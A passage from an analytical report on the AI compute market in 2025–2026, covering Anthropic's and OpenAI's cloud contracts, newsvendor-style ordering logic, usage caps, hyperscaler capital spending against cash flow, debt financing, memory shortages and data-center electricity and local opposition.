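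The figure for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have been wrong, and it had a stake in how investors saw its rival. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, yet by the memo's figures it had 74 percent of OpenAI's power. This could be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Two Amazon sites that mainly or entirely serve Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is plausible.

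Research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a smaller share than the year before. They still took most of Anthropic's compute budget.

The rest of the world's AI compute probably went to smaller developers, companies that run open models, and other kinds of AI, such as video generation, biology and robotics. A slump at the leading developers wouldn't necessarily affect this part of the demand for chips.

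### How developers secure capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies under multi-year contracts. Anthropic's filings for its share offering give the most detailed public account of such contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its figures from the November 10 version.

| Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations | Amount |
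| --- | --- |
| Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Total before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Total to 2045 | $900.9 billion |

Most of this money is for compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even for capacity it doesn't use. It pays only as the suppliers deliver, so a late data center delays both the chips and the payments.

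OpenAI has published less than Anthropic. Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* that OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from a forecast of $665 billion earlier in the year, and plans to have 30 gigawatts by then. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of $50 billion for 2026. These figures are forecasts, whereas Anthropic's are obligations it has already signed, so comparing them doesn't show which company will have more compute.

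A large customer can also help its supplier borrow. Meta promised to buy any GPUs that the cloud company Nebius fails to sell, which lets Nebius borrow on Meta's credit, one of its executives told The Information. CoreWeave's customers go further and prepay part of the construction cost.

Developers that can use Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's can seek capacity from more suppliers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and uses software to assign jobs among them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes the company as saying that this took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic's agreements include up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, nearly 1 gigawatt of which is due by the end of 2026, and another 5 from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, starting in 2027.

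The cloud companies also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first and learn about its plans from its orders. It has therefore begun to lease data centers more directly, through partners that find the land and power and manage the buildings. It has agreed to pay these partners $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

Anthropic's most unusual supplier is SpaceX, whose AI division develops the rival Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, the largest known AI site until the middle of 2025. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the site at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available within a month, which is sooner than any new building could have provided them. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Elon Musk, who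 runs SpaceX, as saying that the company could spare the site because it had already moved training to Colossus 2.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the deal covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent an hour, more than twice the going rate for one-year contracts that spring. If Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 is as large as Colossus 1, the price is about $2.85. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

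Anthropic and SpaceX can each cancel their arrangement on 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic has still kept expanding the arrangement, and by October its deals with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were late. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, describes current demand as the immediate concern. With as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2, such a site would hold 25,000 to 37,000 H100-equivalents, around 2 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Small sites take more work per chip, so companies with enough capacity would have little reason to look for them.

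### How much to order before demand is known

Inventory theorists have studied this kind of decision as the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a unit of compute costs c a year whether or not anyone uses it, and brings in r if customers do. Another unit is worth ordering as long as

r × (probability that demand exceeds the order) > c

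The developer should stop when that probability has fallen to c/r. At that point, the probability that its order covers demand is

1 − c/r = (r − c)/r

If r is twice c, the developer should buy enough chips to meet its median forecast of demand. If r is four times c, it should buy enough to meet the 75th percentile of its forecast, which demand has a one-in-four chance of exceeding.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is a ratio of 2.1, which implies ordering enough compute for about the 52nd percentile of forecast demand. Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt costs $10 million to $15 million and brings in up to $50 million, which implies ordering for the 70th to 80th percentile. Anthropic's ratio is lower partly because its compute bill includes research and training. Both ratios are averages, and the last megawatt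 probably earns less than the average one, which would justify a smaller order.

If r = 2c, a developer that follows this rule perfectly will still run short of chips in half of all years and have spare chips in the other half. A shortage in one year may therefore mean only that demand exceeded the median of the forecast, so it isn't evidence that demand is unbounded.

The rule also leaves out the risk of bankruptcy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute on that basis. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead,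 it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill.

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic wants to be safe "even in the 10th percentile scenario", as quoted in Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. This doesn't mean buying only enough compute for that scenario. It means that weak sales should still pay for whatever compute the company has ordered:

c × order ≤ r × (10th percentile of demand)

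Suppose a developer's median forecast for demand is 10 gigawatts, with a 10% chance that it is below 3 and a 10% chance that it is above 33, and that the logarithm of demand follows a bell curve.

| Revenue per unit used | Most profitable order on average | Largest order that weak sales would pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5c | 6.7 GW | 4.5 GW |
| 2c | 10 GW | 6 GW |
| 3c | 15 GW | 9 GW |
| 4c | 18.8 GW | 12 GW |

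Amodei's rule cuts the order by a third or more in every row. Developers with high margins can order more, and Amodei said that margins determine how much of a buffer Anthropic has. Savings also allow a larger order, because a company can use them to survive a bad year. A developer whose investors will cover its losses can order an amount closer to the one in the middle column.

### What rivals and late rentals change

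A customer who can't get enough Claude may switch to ChatGPT and stay there. Suppose each unit of unmet demand also costs the developer c in future profit. If r = 2c, a unit of compute is worth 3c when someone needs it, and the best order rises from the 50th to the 67th percentile of demand.

Spare chips also have value because the developer can use them for research or sublet them. If these uses recover half the chips' cost, the best order again rises to the 67th percentile. SpaceX has shown that a developer with weak demand can rent out a whole site. But subletting earns little when every developer has spare chips at once.

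The chance to rent later has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer can always rent capacity at the last minute for 1.5c, and pays this only if the demand appears. Ordering ahead costs c either way, so it is worthwhile only for units that the developer is at least two thirds sure to need, which means buying for the 33rd percentile of demand. If late capacity is available only half of the time, the best order is at the 43rd percentile.

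Rivalry can also make developers order more in total than the market needs. Suppose two developers compete for 10 gigawatts of demand, and each is equally likely to win 8 gigawatts or 2. If a gigawatt in use earns four times its cost, each developer should order 8, because the last 6 have an even chance of being used and so earn twice their cost on average. Together they order 16 gigawatts for a market of 10. If a gigawatt in use earns only 1.5 times its cost, those last 6 would lose money on average, so each developer orders only 2, and 6 gigawatts of demand go unserved. Competition inflates orders when margins are high, as they are now, and those orders would shrink if margins fell, even with the same number of users.

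If the loser in this example could rent its spare capacity to the winner, the two would need only 10 gigawatts between them. The lease of Colossus 1 worked this way, letting Anthropic serve more customers in 2026 without requiring new chips.

The value of buying more compute also depends directly on how much rivals buy. Amodei questioned whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than buying $300 billion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

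### Anthropic's caution and OpenAI's early buying

In the same interview, Amodei said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors. He suspected some of them had never worked out their risks in a spreadsheet. He had earlier accused unnamed companies of "YOLO-ing", or gambling recklessly, which The Decoder read as a criticism of OpenAI. Amodei was raising money at the time, so he had reason to present his company as the careful one. But the numbers fit his description, as OpenAI had about a third more power than Anthropic at the end of 2025 and was planning for 30 gigawatts.

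Demand then came in far above Anthropic's forecast. Amodei said in May that the company had prepared for revenue to grow tenfold a year, "and yet we saw 80x", as quoted by VentureBeat. The 80x was the first quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, which means revenue tripled in three months. At the planned pace, annualized revenue would have grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $16 billion at the end of March. It reached $30 billion.

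Anthropic responded by ordering much more. In late 2025 it told investors it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029. By November 2026 its obligations through 2030 were two and a half times that, although revenue growth had slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent on the second quarter, a rate that would multiply revenue about 4.4 times in a year. He blames the slowdown on models that customers liked less and stronger competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again.

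Anthropic is therefore less cautious than it was. At its third-quarter rate, it would take in $67 billion over a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in the next 12 months. It also had $131 billion in cash, so a year without growth wouldn't ruin it. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time, while most of its bills are fixed.

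OpenAI's early buying of compute let it offer customers more usage in the spring. Asked why its coding agent Codex offered more use for the money than Claude Code, Lennart Heim told Scientific American that OpenAI simply had more compute. Anthropic still earned more, with annualized revenue above $65 billion by September, compared with a little over $40 billion at OpenAI in July, though the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic's caution lost it some customers' goodwill and probably meant it paid a high price for Colossus 1. It could still buy enough compute to relieve most of the shortage, but in another year it might not have found a rival with a spare data center.

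### Caps, prices and dropped products

A developer without enough compute can limit usage, delay new customers or buy expensive capacity elsewhere, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic limited usage in March 2026 and bought expensive capacity elsewhere in May.

Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak hours, and stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. According to Alderson, it also lowered the default effort of its Opus 4.6 model, so the model reasons less before answering, and temporarily removed three older models from Claude Code. Each model a company offers needs its own chips, so removing the less popular ones lets the rest run in larger batches. Anthropic's chatbot was available 98.92 percent of the time in one 30-day period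 that spring, the equivalent of almost eight hours of downtime.

Peak-hour limits can end a shortage without new chips by moving requests to quieter hours. Suppose a company's chips can handle 100 requests an hour, and customers send 140 an hour by day and 40 by night. The average is 90, so the chips could handle everything if customers moved 40 requests an hour from day to night. A company can therefore turn users away every afternoon even though its total capacity exceeds total demand. But developers use quiet hours for training, so the night capacity isn't idle.

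Anthropic loosened these limits when it got more compute, which is the best evidence that a lack of compute had caused them. On the day it announced the SpaceX deal, it doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, ended the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers and raised the limits for companies that use its Opus models through the API. If the limits had only been a way of pushing people towards more expensive plans, getting more compute would have given Anthropic no reason to loosen them.

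Scarcity also changed how customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) attributes both the tight caps and a shift to usage-based pricing to Anthropic's struggle to meet developers' needs. Sales under usage-based plans are better evidence of demand than heavy use at a flat rate.

But OpenAI cut prices in July 2026. Small models use little chip time, and competition from cheap Chinese models seems to have influenced that decision more than scarcity did.

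It is easy to blame compute for every unpopular decision, so the table separates what the companies have said from what others have inferred.

| Case | Who attributes it to a lack of compute |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's difficulties in early 2026 | Amodei |
| Higher Claude limits after the Colossus 1 deal | Anthropic |
| Lower default effort and fewer models in Claude Code | Anthropic, according to Alderson |
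| Chips moved from research to OpenAI's image generator, March 2025 | Brockman |
| Low request limits for Gemini subscribers | Logan Kilpatrick of Google |
| Slow growth of Alibaba's cloud | Alibaba Cloud's chief executive |
| Closure of Sora, OpenAI's video service | Scientific American, by implication |

Sora is the weakest example of how chip scarcity affects developers. Scientific American notes that OpenAI began closing it while the number of developers using Codex was rising to four million a week. Generating video takes a lot of compute, so closing Sora freed chips for Codex. But companies also close products that lose money or bore their users, so OpenAI might have closed Sora even if it had enough chips.

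### Research against customers

Amodei uses round numbers to explain how a developer divides compute between research and customers. The developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half of it for research and training and half to serve customers. Customers pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. The developer has to buy the compute first, and demand then determines the split.

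| Compute used by customers | Revenue | Left for research and training | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $33 billion | $100 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

High profits are therefore a sign that the developer bought too little compute, and its research suffers. Amodei says a company can end up "very profitable but have no compute for research". If demand is weak, researchers get more chips than planned, but the company may lose money.

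A developer that moves some of its chips from research to serving customers gives up little progress at first, because research has diminishing returns. Amodei compares research budgets of $50 billion and $70 billion and says the extra $20 billion adds little, because progress depends on the logarithm of compute. But if the developer moved more chips every year, its models would fall behind and its customers would leave.

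Anthropic's finance chief spends 30 to 40 percent of his time on compute, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a transcript of an interview with him. The company moves the same chips between developing models, speeding up its staff's work and serving customers.

Research compute has probably kept growing even where customers have taken a larger share of the total. OpenAI's compute rose about 4.5-fold in 2025. If the share for research and training fell from 65 to 50 percent that year, the amount still grew almost 3.5-fold. Customers' share may since have begun to fall. Dylan Patel said in August 2026 that the leading developers were shifting compute from customers back to research because they expect AI to speed up their own work. This suggests that they now value some research more than the immediate revenue from serving more customers.

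### Smaller and Chinese developers

Large customers can pay more for chips, and their credit ratings also give them an advantage. Lenders readily finance a data center for a customer with good credit, so a cloud company that wants to borrow will prefer a contract with Meta to one with a startup that might fail within three years. Startups have to rent the remaining chips, usually for short periods at market rates. A rise in rents hurts them more than it hurts OpenAI, whose long contracts cover most of its needs.

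Chinese developers also face American export controls, which restrict sales of the best chips to China. Dylan Patel estimates that less than 10 percent of new compute goes to China, though he thinks its developers need less. An October 2026 report summary in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of six leading Chinese firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Low revenue limits how many chips these firms can buy, but a lack of chips also limits what they can sell, so the figures don't show which problem is more serious.

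Alibaba was short of compute before Anthropic was. In November 2025 the head of its cloud business said it couldn't install servers as fast as customer demand was growing. Four months later, according to Alderson, its largest Qwen model was producing about six tokens a second on OpenRouter, so a 1,000-token answer took almost three minutes. Alderson doubts that export controls fully explain this, because Alibaba Cloud's international business is headquartered in Singapore and serves customers worldwide.

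### Whether scarcity concentrates the industry

Dylan Patel predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. He argues that they earn more from each megawatt than anyone else, so they can outbid others for compute. The higher revenue then pays for better models, which bring in still more revenue.

The trend so far points toward OpenAI and Anthropic holding a larger share of the world's compute. They had about 18 percent of running compute at the end of 2025, if 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026 and they take a third of the additions, their share will reach 27 percent. If the stock then keeps growing at that rate, they would have to take about 54 percent of everything added in 2027 and 2028 to hold half of it by the end of 2028.

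Their plans make that possible but not certain. OpenAI has forecast capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. Outside analysts expect it to have 5 or 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so if the forecast means 12, OpenAI would add 6 or 7 in a year. If Anthropic added the same amount, the two would take 50 to 58 percent of the 24 gigawatts of data centers in advanced construction for 2027. Their share would be 30 to 47 percent if the industry built 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, as Amodei guessed in February.

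In a slower scenario from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. They would reach 40 percent in about two and a half years and roughly 80 percent in five, after which they could grow only as fast as chip production does.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue with less compute, which suggests that compute doesn't decide who wins. SpaceXAI owned two of the world's largest sites but had so little use for one that it rented it to Anthropic. Better products attracted customers to Anthropic, which then got more compute. Scarcity speeds up this process, because a developer with weak demand can earn more by renting out its chips than by running its own models. Such rentals also let a newcomer with a popular model get chips without building its own sites, if it can pay.

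Suppliers also slow concentration. If Nvidia keeps to its policy of filling orders in sequence, the leaders can't just outbid everyone else for its chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic and profit from its growth, but each can keep chips for its own AI products. OpenAI and Anthropic may come to use most of the world's compute while other companies own it and decide who gets the next contract.

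High entry costs could concentrate the industry even without a chip shortage. Amodei expects "three, maybe four" leading AI developers, as in cloud computing. A newcomer would need perhaps $100 billion and rare skills, and its arrival would reduce everyone's profits. If scarcity is the main cause of concentration, smaller developers should win back some of their share once chips are plentiful and cheaper, but this will help them much less if the main cause is entry costs, because the leaders will buy more chips too.

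As OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest buyers, grow, total demand for chips depends more on their forecasts. If they took half of all new chips and both cut their orders by 40 percent, total orders would fall by 20 percent even if nobody else changed plans. Their contracts would delay such a fall, since Anthropic owes minimum payments even for capacity it doesn't use. Cloud companies would still be paid, but they could rent the unused chips to other customers before ordering more.

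## How far money, factories and power allow growth to continue

Until 2026, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers with the cash their businesses brought in. Most of them now spend more than that, so they are selling bonds and new shares. Shortages of memory, chip packaging and grid connections are also delaying what they have already ordered. If spending keeps growing at its recent pace, money will probably become the tightest limit around 2028.

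### Spending overtakes cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a company collects from customers after paying its running costs. Since early 2023, capex had grown about 70 percent a year and cash flow about 23 percent. If those trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter.

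*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that five Big Tech companies spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure and took in $542.9 billion in cash flow in the first nine months of 2026. Capital expenditure had never before exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), it first did so in the second quarter.

Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capex. The quarterly figures below come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

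| Company | When capex would overtake cash flow, on trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Oracle's capex had already overtaken its operating cash flow by June. Alphabet and Meta crossed that line well ahead of their trends, though a single quarter can mislead. Alphabet, for example, had paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and was stocking up on TPUs to sell. But the fine explains only part of its deficit, and the wider figures also look worse than the trend. For four large cloud companies, 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) puts the year's growth at 108 percent for capex and only 10.4 percent for operating cash flow.

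Companies with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because depreciation spreads a data center's cost over many years. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

The five companies first freed up money by cutting share buybacks, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion according to Ehsan. Little is left to cut, so they have to fund further growth with outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares, according to The Decoder. Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reports that in October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in dollars since 2017, and Meta was selling $35 billion of stock.

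The sums needed grow quickly. Suppose capex and cash flow both come to $760 billion in 2026 and then follow Epoch AI's growth rates.

| Year | Capex | Operating cash flow | Gap to fill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $0.76 trillion | $0.76 trillion | 0 |
| 2027 | $1.29 trillion | $0.93 trillion | $0.36 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.20 trillion | $1.15 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.73 trillion | $1.41 trillion | $2.32 trillion |

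The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That implies total issuance of about $3.8 trillion. Filling the 2028 gap with bonds alone would take more than a quarter of that total, and filling the 2029 gap would take about 60 percent. Shares, leases and private loans would supply some of the money, but at some point in those two years investors would have to give up a good deal of other lending to keep AI growing at 70 percent.

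The credit rating agency S&P has a milder forecast, with negative cash flow for six hyperscalers in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery by 2029. That recovery would require capex to slow or revenue to grow faster. S&P has still changed its outlook on Meta to negative and expects the company to run a $71 billion cash deficit in 2027, according to *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (פדובה, 2026).

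### Whether investors will keep lending

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's borrowing in detail and is fairly optimistic about financing. Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and $15.2 billion for five data centers.

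A company set up to finance Anthropic's TPUs borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Most of the protected debt carries 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion, which is repaid last, carries 8.5 percent.

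That difference in interest rates has a small effect on yearly payments. Repaying $34.5 billion in five equal yearly installments costs $8.1 billion a year at 5.75 percent and $8.8 billion at 8.5 percent. A company that expects the chips to be profitable is unlikely to give them up because the payments are 8 percent higher. Higher interest rates alone would therefore do little to slow chip purchases, but the purchases would stop if lenders refused to lend.

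Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The timing supports this, because investors arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged, based on what they expected. It is less clear that borrowing backed by other companies' guarantees can grow much larger. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. On the same terms, that would mean about $690 billion of debt, of which Broadcom would guarantee up to $580 billion. Google guarantees the rent on the data centers, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that its parent, Alphabet, has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its 2026 capex. Lenders may start to wonder whether the guarantors could honor all their commitments at once.

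The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warns about that kind of arrangement. It calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says trouble in one area has become more likely to spread. The Bank estimates hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Some of these are hard to find in the accounts. Meta, for example, will provide only 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

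The two assessments are compatible because Epoch AI asked whether a fast-growing developer could raise its next $50 billion, while the Bank asked what would happen if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Credit can be plentiful for years and then disappear within weeks. Financing conditions have worsened since early 2026. Government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several countries, and the Bank suspects that AI borrowing is helping to push interest rates up. In one week of November, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though they recovered part of it.

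Money may already be the main limit on growth for smaller cloud companies. An article in The Information about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda describes capital, rather than compute, as the primary bottleneck. All three companies have to borrow heavily to grow, and their balance sheets are much weaker than Microsoft's, so their experience doesn't tell us much about the largest buyers.

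### Revenue against spending

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud earned $46 billion, Microsoft's Azure $33 billion and Google's cloud $31 billion. The total of $110 billion was 56 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the same quarter.

New equipment earns money for years, so comparing its yearly cost with the yearly growth in revenue is fairer than comparing one quarter's capex with one quarter's revenue. Alphabet spends about 65 percent of its technical budget on servers and networks, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centers that last 7 to 40 years. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 in those proportions, the buildings last 20 years and investors want a 6 percent return.

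| Yearly cost of the equipment bought in 2026 | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers and networks | $79 billion | $158 billion |
| Buildings | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Return to investors | $44 billion | $44 billion |
| Total | $136 billion | $215 billion |

Quarterly cloud revenue rose by $39 billion over the past year, or $157 billion at an annual rate. Another increase of that size would cover the cost of the 2026 equipment if servers last six years, but would leave little for electricity and staff. It would fall well short if servers last only three years.

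The comparison is rough in both directions. Meta and Google use many of their chips to improve advertising, which earns money outside the cloud, and Amazon's capex includes warehouses. But cloud revenue includes plenty of ordinary computing, and part of the AI revenue comes from developers who are spending investors' money. Google's 103 percent growth also includes sales of TPU hardware, so it overstates the growth in rented computing.

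Some new products aren't yet profitable. Meta told investors that its AI product Muse is "very compute-intensive to run" and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would let it turn a profit once the revenue arrives. If Meta is right, efficiency gains will make the chips it has already bought profitable, but if the revenue doesn't arrive, it will have a strong reason to order fewer.

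AI investment is now large enough to show up in national accounts. American businesses' spending on computers, telecom equipment and data center buildings reached 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024, according to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026). Business investment in software has kept growing at its pre-ChatGPT pace. This does not necessarily mean that demand for AI is weak, because companies that pay by the token may record AI as a running cost, which investment figures leave out.

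### Where chip supply is tight

An AI accelerator combines parts from several factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced processors, prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Memory makers stack thin memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory, which can feed data to the processor fast enough. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a base that carries thousands of connections between them.

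The scarcest part limits how many accelerators can be made. If there are enough processors for 10 million accelerators, enough packaging capacity for 8 million and enough memory for 7 million, buyers get 7 million, and a new packaging plant would not raise that number. Which part is scarcest can also change. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 even Intel, which makes ordinary processors, said a lack of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments.

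Memory looks like the hardest shortage to relieve. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's working memory. The investment bank Jefferies argued in May that this concentration, together with the end of rapid miniaturization, has given the three unusual power over prices, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Memory makers used to fit more data on each wafer every year, but that is getting harder, so they need more factories to increase output.

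High-bandwidth memory makes the problem worse because it takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. If a manufacturer makes 100 wafers of ordinary memory and switches 12 of them to high-bandwidth memory, it loses 12 wafers' worth of ordinary memory and gains only four wafers' worth for AI. AI demand therefore raises the price of phones and laptops. It also raises the price of the servers around the accelerators, so part of the growth in capex pays for more expensive parts instead of more computing.

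A chip factory takes years to build. TSMC started building its first advanced plant in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Micron started work on a new memory factory in Idaho in 2022 and said in late 2025 that the first wafers would come out in mid-2027. A factory then needs more time to reach full output. A large improvement in memory supply therefore seems unlikely before 2028, which fits Amazon's statement that its cloud is sold out into 2028.

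Memory makers also have reason to be careful. All three lost heavily on memory in 2023, when the pandemic boom ended. Customers' commitments to buy, like Alphabet's $924 billion, help persuade the makers to build more, but also move the risk of a glut from the factory owner to the buyer. New supply will probably arrive even if demand falls, because companies rarely abandon a nearly finished factory.

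### Electricity and local consent

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, Asianet Newsable reported. Their electricity use would therefore grow by nearly 16 percent a year, far slower than AI computing is growing. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

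Three quarters of the increase is about 386 terawatt-hours a year, or 44 gigawatts of continuous power. Data centers rarely run at full power, and if they draw two thirds of their capacity on average, this corresponds to about 66 gigawatts of new AI data centers by 2030. Builders have more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in advanced construction for 2027. At that rate, they would build 66 gigawatts in less than three years.

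So either construction will slow well before 2030 or the projection is too low. The agency has good grounds to expect a slowdown. It points to late grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory, and says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support. But the projection describes likely use under governments' stated policies, not the amount of electricity that companies could obtain by paying more.

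Chip owners would be willing to pay more for electricity. Power for an H100 costs only about 15 cents an hour, while the chip rents for around $2.74 an hour. If power cost three times as much, the extra 30 cents would equal 11 percent of the rent. Owners can therefore afford gas turbines and other expensive sources while they wait for a grid connection. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* quotes Dylan Patel as expecting American power supply to keep up and memory to run short first. Turbines also have waiting lists, though, as the delay at Meta's Hyperion site shows.

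AI computing capacity can grow faster than the world's energy capacity. Data centers use less than 2 percent of the world's electricity, so AI can take a larger share of it for years, and each generation of chips does more with the same power. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. A Stanford course page, however, treats energy as the binding limit. It estimates that energy capacity grows 15 percent a year, chip production 45 percent and demand for compute 310 percent, and concludes that usable compute can grow only 15 percent a year. That conclusion wrongly assumes that AI's power supply can grow only as fast as total energy capacity.

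Electricity still causes delays. Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside companies were late in delivering data center capacity. Microsoft had the cash and wanted the capacity, so the cut was due to a supply problem.

Builders also need permission from the people who live nearby. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

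These votes are a poor sample of American opinion, because campaigners tend to force a vote where a project is already unpopular. When a town refuses a data center, the demand for it remains, and the company can look for another town. The company loses time, and perhaps a site with a good grid connection. Statewide bans would matter much more. Factories can ease a shortage of turbines by making more, but more construction will probably increase opposition to data centers.

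### When the leaders run out of headroom

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI points out that this can't last. In its scenario, the two start with 20 percent and grow 4-fold a year while the world grows 3-fold, so after t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles every 2.4 years and would reach 100 percent after 5.6, but the squeeze on everyone else begins earlier.

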